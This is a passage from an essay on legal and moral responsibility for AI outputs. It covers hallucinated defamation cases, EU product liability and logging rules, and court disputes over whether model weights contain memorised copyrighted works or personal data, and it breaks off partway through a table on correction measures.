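Keshet and Leibo's group disagree less about the applicant's case than one would expect. The pragmatic proposal is for long-running agents, especially those without an identifiable owner, and it assumes that the companies behind the underlying models already answer for them. The recruitment tool has a developer, a vendor and an employer, all easy to find, and penalising the model would only give them a way to avoid criticism. A penalty also need not imply moral blame, since a ship can be sold to pay a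 debt without anyone concluding that it behaved badly. Leibo and colleagues would consider this distinction between moral and practical responsibility outdated, but a victim who wants someone to acknowledge a wrong would probably still draw it.

### A missed emergency

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an assistant built on a language model to sort patients' messages. A woman writes that she is sweating and exhausted and that her jaw aches. The assistant marks the message as routine, a nurse leaves it for the next day, and the woman dies of a heart attack that night. Months later, researchers train a probe on 2,000 messages that doctors have labelled urgent or not urgent. The probe ranks her message among the most urgent 1%, and her family concludes that the assistant knew it was urgent.

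The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. As in the study of missed hazards by Basu and colleagues, the probe may only be reacting to alarming words, and the assistant may never have used what the probe detects. The researchers would also have to confirm that her message was not among the 2,000, and that they hadn't tried many probes and reported only the one that flagged her.

Suppose they rule all this out, and her danger was represented in the activations. Nobody at the hospital or the developer knew this at the time. By FitzPatrick's test, their ignorance is culpable only if they could reasonably have been expected to remove it. If the assistant ran on a closed model, the hospital had no activations to examine. The developer had them, but it would have needed the idea of using a probe, labelled messages to train it and some reason to think it would work. Unless other hospitals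 were already using such probes, it seems unfair to blame either of them for not having one, even if the danger is later found to have been represented.

The hospital could also have used the same 2,000 labelled messages to test the assistant without looking inside it, by counting how many urgent messages it marked as routine. If the assistant would have missed 40% of them, the hospital was wrong to rely on it, whatever the activations contained. If the hospital never ran such a test, that is a much better reason to blame it than the lack of a probe, and it would be just as good a reason if a probe had found nothing.

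Because of the probe, the family can now get a better explanation, and the developer knows that its model may contain a usable warning. If either organisation had already seen similar results and ignored them, the judgment of its past conduct would also change, because of what its staff knew, not what the model represented.

Suppose such probes become easy to run and the developer offers one with the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that an organisation can't answer for errors it has no means of detecting. By the same reasoning, its excuse weakens as detection gets easier, and choosing not to switch on the probe starts to resemble ignoring the sign above John's button.

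How much weaker depends on the money and staff time needed to use the probe, including time spent on false alarms. Suppose the assistant marks 10,000 messages a week as routine, and 40 of them are actually urgent. A probe that catches 30 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send about 528 messages back to the nurses. At two minutes each, the nurses would spend nearly 18 hours a week to find 30 urgent messages. Most hospitals would struggle to justify refusing to use such a probe. If it caught only two, or if nobody had tested it on the hospital's own patients, refusing could be sensible.

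Probes that are easy to run would also shift blame between organisations. A hospital that can't examine a closed model depends on the developer to run the probe or supply its results, so a developer that withheld them would share the blame for the hospital's ignorance. Some companies might then choose not to run probes, hoping they can't be blamed for what they don't know. Zimmerman's strict version of the epistemic condition might excuse them if nobody there ever consciously thought that not looking was wrong. Most philosophers would not excuse them, and a decision to avoid finding out is good evidence that somebody suspected what the probe would show.

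If the hospital ran the probe, a flag on the woman's message would appear on a nurse's screen and in the hospital's records. A nurse who read it and left the message until morning would have known that this particular patient might be in danger. Anyone judging the nurse would need to establish only whether the flags were reliable enough to act on and whether she had the time and authority to do so, not what the model had represented.

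## Liability for false or harmful outputs

Courts can settle most disputes over a model's output without knowing what the model represented internally. Some legal rules make a company liable only if its staff were at fault, so the court examines what they knew and how careful they were. Under other rules, a company can be liable without fault, either because the output counts as its own statement or because its product was not safe enough. None of these rules requires reading the model's activations, but the difficulty of explaining a model can still decide who wins.

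### An invented accusation in Georgia

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which the law firm Haynes Boone describes as the first known thoroughly reasoned US decision on defamation by AI. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After Riehl asked more questions, it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl learned within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and never published it.

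Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her reasons at length. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than the model's data. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss. Either point was enough to defeat Walters's claim, but Cason also found that he had not shown any fault by OpenAI, and this finding matters most for other cases.

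Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for all errors, however hard it had worked to prevent them, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none.

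The developer of the recruitment tool in the earlier example could expect about 200 false accusations a year. That may be enough for moral blame if the risk was unreasonable. But a court that followed Cason's reasoning would not hold the developer liable on the error rate alone. The applicant would also have to show what the developer should have done differently, such as checking every reported conviction against court records.

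Walters was a public figure, so he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ill will is not required. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a later Delaware case, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) quotes Cason's finding that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not challenge that testimony.

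Opacity helps the defendant under this standard. If nobody can predict a particular output, nobody can know in advance that it will be false. If researchers later found a signal in the activations, that would not change what anyone at OpenAI had known.

The decision comes from one trial court, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. He adds that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge whether it had been careful enough. The media law blog Inforrm expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI answers and stop checking them.

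The applicant would have a stronger claim than Walters because a recruiter believed the accusation, the applicant lost a job over it, and a private person usually has to prove only negligence. Haynes Boone describes two real disputes with some of these features. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and a court sent the case to arbitration. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over a false statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River, and says that customers left after seeing the statement.

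### What a warning changes

OpenAI had received no complaint about Walters before ChatGPT accused him. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says by contrast that he warned Google repeatedly. He is suing over 22 statements he says its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

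In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the complaint's factual claims and decides only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so Adams did not find Google liable. She also did not rule on whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed to assume that it can for its motion.

The parties treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, these would usually be a reporter and an editor. No employee chose the words of a chatbot's answer, and Adams found hardly any case law on who is responsible for them. She noted that teams build and manage such tools, and she would not assume that Google's legal department had no part in policing their output.

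The legal department matters because Starbuck says it received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams described one way these letters could help him prove malice. They may have identified the same false statements and reached the people who police the outputs, and those people may have done nothing when they could have acted. She has not seen the letters, so Starbuck will have to prove each step with evidence from Google's files and staff.

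Even a clear warning may cover only some of a model's later false claims. Suppose Google received a letter complaining that its chatbot had falsely placed Starbuck at the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. If the chatbot repeated this two weeks later, someone at Google would have known it was false. If it invented a shooting two months later, the letter would show that Google knew its system tended to invent crimes about him, but not that anyone knew about that particular falsehood. No court has yet decided whether ignoring such a tendency is reckless.

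Starbuck also relies on the AI's outputs about itself. He alleges that they included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wants the court to disbelieve all of the AI's outputs except these. Adams declined to disregard the alleged admissions before the parties had gathered evidence, because she could not rule out that the system can examine its own programming.

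A model's statements about its own design and use will probably be weak evidence at a trial. In the introspection experiments, models could sometimes detect an artificial change to their activations, but that is very different from knowing why engineers made a design choice. A model also has no record of how many people received an answer unless somebody gives it one. Google's internal messages and usage logs could provide much better evidence on both points.

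Google's motion did not rely on Section 230, the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-host explain why Section 230 offers no protection for content that an AI system generates. Google did make a similar argument in Germany, claiming that its AI summaries only displayed information from other people's websites.

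### Summaries as Google's own statements

The Munich Regional Court, or LG München I (2026), rejected that argument on 28 May 2026 in a case brought by a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries (26 O 869/26). When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google then displayed an AI Overview, a generated summary, with the answer "Yes" and accusations that the companies lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, among other things. The summary cited a law firm's article about someone else.

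German law allows people and companies to demand that others stop violating their rights, without having to prove fault. The main question was whether Google was directly responsible for the violation. An ordinary search engine is responsible for the pages it lists only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court held that the Overview was different because it was Google's own statement. The system composed it in its own words and under its own headings, added advice on what to do, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

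The court also rejected Google's other defences:

| Google's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Users can follow the links, and they know not to trust AI blindly | Being able to check a statement does not remove liability for it, and nothing in the summary warned that it was unreliable |
| The publishers had not reported an obvious violation | Google could compare the summary with its sources, even if the violation was not obvious |
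| Customers had complained online about similar practices | Reviews by unknown users do not show that the accusations are true |
| The summary no longer appears | It could appear again, and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty |
| Liability would make AI in search engines impossible | Google offered no evidence for this, and people can search without the summaries |

The first defence resembles the one that worked for OpenAI. The outcomes differed partly because Riehl had received warnings and never fully believed the output, whereas the Munich court considered how an ordinary user would read a summary without warnings. But the court also observed that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links, and that reasoning would apply to most AI products.

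The judgment leaves unclear whether a company would lose a similar case if it corrected a false summary as soon as it heard about it. The court considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after someone complains, but did not need to decide. The publishers had complained in February 2026, first by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through an online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later.

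Google also could not show that the most damaging factual claims were true, which German law requires of whoever spreads them. The publishers had to disprove a less damaging claim, that they worked with a certain debt collector, and lost on that point because they offered no evidence.

Some of the accusations, such as "dubious business practices", counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. The court gave this protection less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It therefore treated the words as Google's without finding that anyone at Google, or the model, believed them, so this kind of liability does not depend on whether models have beliefs.

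The unpredictability of AI output counted against Google. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) attributes the continuing risk of repetition to the AI's "black box" character. The judgment does not use that phrase, but it similarly reasons that, even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure the algorithms would not produce the accusations again. In Georgia, the difficulty of predicting output had helped to show that OpenAI was not at fault.

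Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour on AI texts that named a company's branded perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. As SKW Schwarz explains, the court found that the texts stayed close to the search results and that Google was not using the trademarks to advertise its own products. The two rulings concern different areas of law and are compatible. Together they suggest that the further a summary departs from its sources, the more likely it is to count as the provider's own statement.

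Google said on 12 June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says Google considers the ruling wrong and most of its summaries accurate, but concedes that some lose context or misinterpret web content. The order is only an interim injunction, and German procedure does not allow such cases to go beyond the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore settle the question only if the parties also fought a full lawsuit.

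Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, but the injunction does not compensate the publishers. To get compensation, they would usually have to prove intent or negligence. If the applicant relied on this ruling, he might be able to stop a company from repeating the false claim that he was convicted, but to get compensation for the lost job he would need to prove fault or find another legal basis.

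### Blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The statute, AB 316, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system that allegedly caused the harm.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. The developer of the recruitment tool could not use the defense that the model invented the conviction on its own, but it could argue that the vendor left the developer's warning out of the manual and that the recruiter should have checked. A defendant could also use Matthias's argument that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. That claim would be much weaker if the developer's own tests had revealed the problem.

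### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier when the manufacturer has most of the evidence.

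Suppose that in 2027 a company starts selling the hospital assistant from the earlier example. The assistant marks the woman's message as routine, she dies of a heart attack, and her family sues the company.

| What someone has to show | Who must show it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is plausible, so the company must disclose evidence | Family | Her message, the "routine" label, a doctor's opinion |
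| The assistant was defective | Family, unless the court presumes it | The company's test results |
| The defect caused her death | Family, unless the court presumes it | A cardiologist's report, hospital records |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Company | The state of research when it sold the assistant |

Once the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, but the court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Suppose the company's tests show that the assistant marked 30 of 200 urgent messages about heart problems (15%) as routine, although the company had promised in the manual that the rate would be no more than 2%. The family could probably prove the defect with these figures alone. If the company refused to disclose the tests, the court would presume that the assistant was defective.

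The company might also disclose everything it has without settling the matter, for example because it never tested messages like hers. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult for the family, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the family shows that they are likely. The family could ask a doctor to write 50 messages describing similar symptoms. If the assistant marked 12 of them as routine, a court might well find a defect likely.

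The family would not have to explain how the model works. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and it mentions cases where a claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings to prove the causal link. The model's opacity therefore makes it easier for the family to obtain a presumption, which the company then has to disprove. The company might do so by showing that the woman would have died even with treatment that evening. It would still owe the family the full amount if a careless nurse had contributed to the death.

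One missed emergency would not normally make the assistant defective. If it missed 1% of urgent messages and experienced nurses missed 5%, the company could argue that people were not entitled to expect anything safer. A court would still have to decide on a standard, and reading the model's activations would not help it do so.

The company can also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although the directive allows member states to exclude this defence in some circumstances. The company's own ignorance is not enough. The relevant defect here is that the assistant misses emergencies, which an ordinary test with labelled messages could reveal, even if nobody could have seen the flaw inside the model. The defence is more plausible for failures that appear only in rare circumstances. If probes or other tools could detect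 those failures reliably, the defence would cover fewer cases, even for companies that chose not to use the tools.

The directive would probably not help the applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost job or a damaged reputation alone. He might have a claim if the accusation caused a diagnosed depression, but it would still be unclear whether the accusation came from a defect in a product or was merely false information.

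EU law treats the two differently. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a reader was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. A tool that sorts messages fails at its function when it misses an emergency, so the family's claim is fairly safe from this objection. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a harder case. The manufacturer could compare it to the newspaper, and the claimant could reply that the software generated the advice.

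### Records that a claimant could use

The right to disclosure is little use if nobody kept the relevant records. The EU AI Act requires some systems to generate records automatically, especially those it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. These duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

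From then on, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including how it designed and tested the system, for ten years. An applicant who learns of the false conviction a year later might therefore find the test results but no record of his own case.

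These duties can also affect who wins a product liability case. According to the directive's preamble, a court should presume that a product is defective if it cannot log its operation as the law requires. A company that built its system without logging could not benefit from the missing evidence. The presumption helps claimants only with the kinds of harm that the directive covers, and only once the logging duty applies.

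The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation must explain the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision. An employer could comply by telling the applicant that it rejected him because the summary reported a conviction. He could then prove that his record was clean, which may be all he wants, but neither he nor the employer would know why the model produced the accusation.

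Reports of serious incidents are mainly useful for revealing patterns. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten if someone has died. The woman's death would qualify if the assistant was a high-risk system and had contributed to it. A false accusation would qualify only if it breached EU law protecting fundamental rights. If a hundred hospitals had reported missed heart attacks, the company could hardly claim ignorance, but the reports would not show what happened in any one case.

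The main US state laws on advanced AI address much larger harms than an invented criminal conviction. California's SB 53 concentrates on risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. It requires the biggest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for such reports from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (*The Paypers*, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

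A less prominent California rule would help the applicant more. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including each decision's inputs and outputs. If the employer had complied, the applicant could obtain the summary, and perhaps the documents behind it, long after a log kept for six months had been deleted.

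To explain why the tool falsely reported a conviction, investigators would need the exact version of the model, its settings, and the complete input, including any hidden instructions and any documents the tool had retrieved. The input alone might explain the error, for example if the tool had retrieved a court report about another man with the same name. Investigators would then not need to examine the model's activations. If the input contained nothing about a conviction, the developer could rerun the model on the same input and recompute the activations, but they would still be difficult to interpret.

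The AI Act does not clearly require anyone to keep this whole set of records. It specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, it mainly describes what the logs are for. A log could satisfy an auditor by recording that the tool processed an application at 10:42 and returned a summary, without preserving the text of the application or the summary. The ten-year rule covers documentation and does not expressly include weights. If the developer had deleted the old weights by the time the applicant sued, no one could recompute the activations behind the accusation, even with a perfect copy of the input.

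## Disputes over whether weights contain a text or personal data

The applicant may need the developer to keep its old weights as evidence. But if those weights contain a songwriter's lyrics or another person's private details, keeping them may break the law. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, and data protection law gives people rights over stored information about them. Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a model's weights contain such material, and they disagree.

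### How researchers test for memorisation

The usual test for memorisation starts with a passage from the training data. Researchers give the model the first part, often 50 tokens, and see whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. If they have the token probabilities, they can calculate the chance of this without generating anything:

$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{50} \Pr(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\ t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

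Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the true continuation. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, $p$ is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, $p$ is about 0.005, and at 0.2, which would be quite high for ordinary unseen prose, it is about 10⁻³⁵. Someone who tries $n$ times gets the passage at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so a passage with a $p$ of 0.005 has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

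Using calculations like these, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. They found that it could reproduce far less of most other books, so how much of one text a model can reproduce is a poor guide to how much it can reproduce of another.

Lawyers need a definition of memorisation that does not depend on one particular test. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. Extraction is when a user sets out to get such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model produces one, whatever the user intended. By this definition, a model may have memorised thousands of song lyrics even if the chatbot's filter blocks all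 of them.

A model's output can match a text for reasons other than memorization. The user may have pasted part of the text into the prompt, the system may have found it on the web, or the passage may be a stock phrase that anyone could write. Once researchers have ruled these out, the text must be recoverable from the weights. They still don't know which weights are responsible, because the test only compares inputs with outputs. The text could depend on a few weights or on millions that also serve other purposes, especially if features overlap in superposition. A failed test is weaker evidence that the text is absent than a successful test is that it is present, since a different prompt might have worked.

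### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely agreed, holding that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law.

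The evidence was ChatGPT's outputs, which had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* stresses that ChatGPT did this without internet access, which ruled out a web search. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics used in training and considered the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance. It did not ask GEMA to identify which weights held them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%".

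OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from training data and do not store particular texts. Several critics of the judgment take a similar view. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the evidence showed only what ChatGPT could be induced to write, and that the court added assumptions about what those outputs revealed of the parameters. According to Pinsent Masons, others hold that a model keeps information only in atomised form and assembles it when prompted, so no work is present beforehand.

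The second objection seems too strong to me as a general rule, because compressed files also contain no readable words and have to be reassembled.

Decompressing such a file always returns the same text, while a model may return many different texts. This difference hardly matters for lyrics with token probabilities near 100%, but it makes the comparison with a file much weaker for a passage that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

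More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, but neither the US copyright statute nor earlier cases settle whether weights that might or might not produce a work are a copy of it. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will find a copy only where someone can extract the work straightforwardly, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he previously represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in some of these lawsuits.

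Extraction tests also fit a broader change in how claimants prove copying. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang on Copyright Proof in AI Systems* (2026), Jie Wang argues that training destroys the record of which source contributed what to an output. Wang proposes that courts instead check how the developer trained the model, whether the model can retain what it absorbed, and what the output looks like, and then rule out explanations that don't involve the source.

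OpenAI also relied on an EU exception that lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis to find patterns. The Munich court accepted the exception for assembling training data but not for memorisation, because the lyrics stayed in the finished model and served no further analysis. Commentators disagree about how much training this leaves lawful. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reads the judgment as excluding the training process itself, while Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads it as allowing training that does not lead to memorisation. The second reading makes it hard for developers to know in advance whether training will be lawful, because they can't be sure which texts a model will memorise.

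The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and held it liable for damages. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### The same reasoning applied to music

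On 31 July 2026, the same chamber ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six compositions. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that the judges did their own musicological analysis in a 143-page judgment. They ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters or other data structures in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany.

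The judges compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which count as copies even though they discard some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison answers the objection that a copy must be exact, but it does not settle how easy a work must be to recover. A single matching output can show that a melody is recoverable, provided the prompt didn't supply it and chance is implausible, but it can't show how often the model would reproduce it.

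The court also applied US law to the training done in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. According to Conventus Law, the court could hear that part of the case because of a German venue rule for collecting societies, so an individual songwriter might not be able to bring the same claim. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second adds little independent support for the chamber's view of memorisation until a higher court rules.

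### Photographs in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and had abandoned its copyright claim about outputs. It still argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which Stability had imported into the UK.

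Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it was actually a copy. She wrote, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), that training had changed the weights but "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works".

The London judge did not have to decide a dispute over memorisation, so the ruling contradicts the Munich court less directly than it seems to. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that Getty did not argue that the model was or contained a copy of its photographs. Getty argued that the law didn't require a copy if making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright.

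| | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno | Getty v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text | Music | Images |
| Legal question about the weights | Are they a reproduction? | Are they a reproduction? | Are they an imported "infringing copy"? |
| Evidence that they hold the works | Near-verbatim lyrics | Outputs matching the compositions | Getty did not argue that they do |
| Result on the weights | Infringement | Infringement | No infringement |

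The type of model probably explains less than the other two differences, because image models can memorise too. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 350,000 heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and found about a hundred near-copies. This tiny share suggests that a typical Getty photograph was not recoverable, but it does not support a general rule that image models store nothing. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because some older versions produced images with its watermarks, so the weights had evidently retained a mark that appeared on a great many photographs, even if not the photographs themselves.

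If Getty had shown that simple prompts returned particular photographs, the London court would have faced a question much closer to the one in Munich. It might still have reached a different answer from the Munich court, but that can't be inferred from the existing judgments.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she calls the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Even a victory for Getty could have a limited effect. Users import weights into the UK only when they download the model, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), and the web version runs on servers abroad.

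### The first case at the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice may soon rule on a case that touches on the same questions. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics of the plan, neither of which appeared in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

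Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. For completeness, he adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters, including the status of the trained model, are provisional.

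The part of the opinion most relevant to Like Company concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering. Szpunar thinks an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. His opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow his advice and dismiss the training questions, the Munich appeal court will get little guidance on memorised lyrics.

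### Personal data in weights

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, whereas data protection law covers facts about people. A model that cannot reproduce one sentence of a news report may still correctly output that a man named in the report was convicted of fraud. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, however it is worded and whether or not it is true.

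In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships between them, which in the authority's view no longer carry information about a particular person. On this view, people could demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The authority also argued that unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

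The argument from tokens is weak on its own. A name in an ordinary file is also stored as numbers, and splitting it into fragments doesn't matter if the system can reliably put them back together. The authority has a better argument where extraction takes disproportionate effort, because whether someone is identifiable under EU law depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them.

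The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a case-by-case test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. Developers have to document why they think their model passes.

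This test resembles the extraction tests in copyright, but it could also cover information that can be found only by examining the model's internals. Gekhman and colleagues tested facts that included people's marriages, and in some cases a probe ranked the right answer first even though none of a thousand sampled answers contained it. Someone with the weights, labelled examples and a list of candidates might therefore learn a spouse's name that someone with only the chatbot probably would not. Whether that counts as a means reasonably likely to be used depends on who has access and what the information is worth to them, so it would be difficult to apply the same answer to a closed model and one that anyone can download.

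In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people but not for a recipient who reasonably cannot. The case did not concern AI, but by analogy the same weights might be personal data for one holder and not for another. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. The decision came in an urgent proceeding about whether Meta could use the posts, and it does not settle what rights people have against the finished model.

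### False statements about named people

The privacy group noyb has tested these rules on errors through complaints. In 2024, it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. In March 2025, it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he used ChatGPT, it produced a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, along with correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

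The correct details about Holmen may have come from the weights, but the murder was invented. The model could have produced it from patterns in crime reports. An extraction test can't settle whether an invented accusation was "in" the weights, because there is no original to compare it with. The written answer, however, is clearly information about Holmen. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a European task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that telling users outputs may be unreliable is not enough to meet this requirement.

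The location of the error may therefore matter less to the job applicant than the Hamburg dispute suggests. Both the Hamburg authority and the European board allow him to object to the false summary, though they might disagree about whether he can demand a change to the weights.

### What correction or deletion could mean

Since weights contain no separate record to correct or delete, developers have to use substitutes, and each changes something different:

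| Measure | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name or claim in the output | What users see | Everything in the weights |
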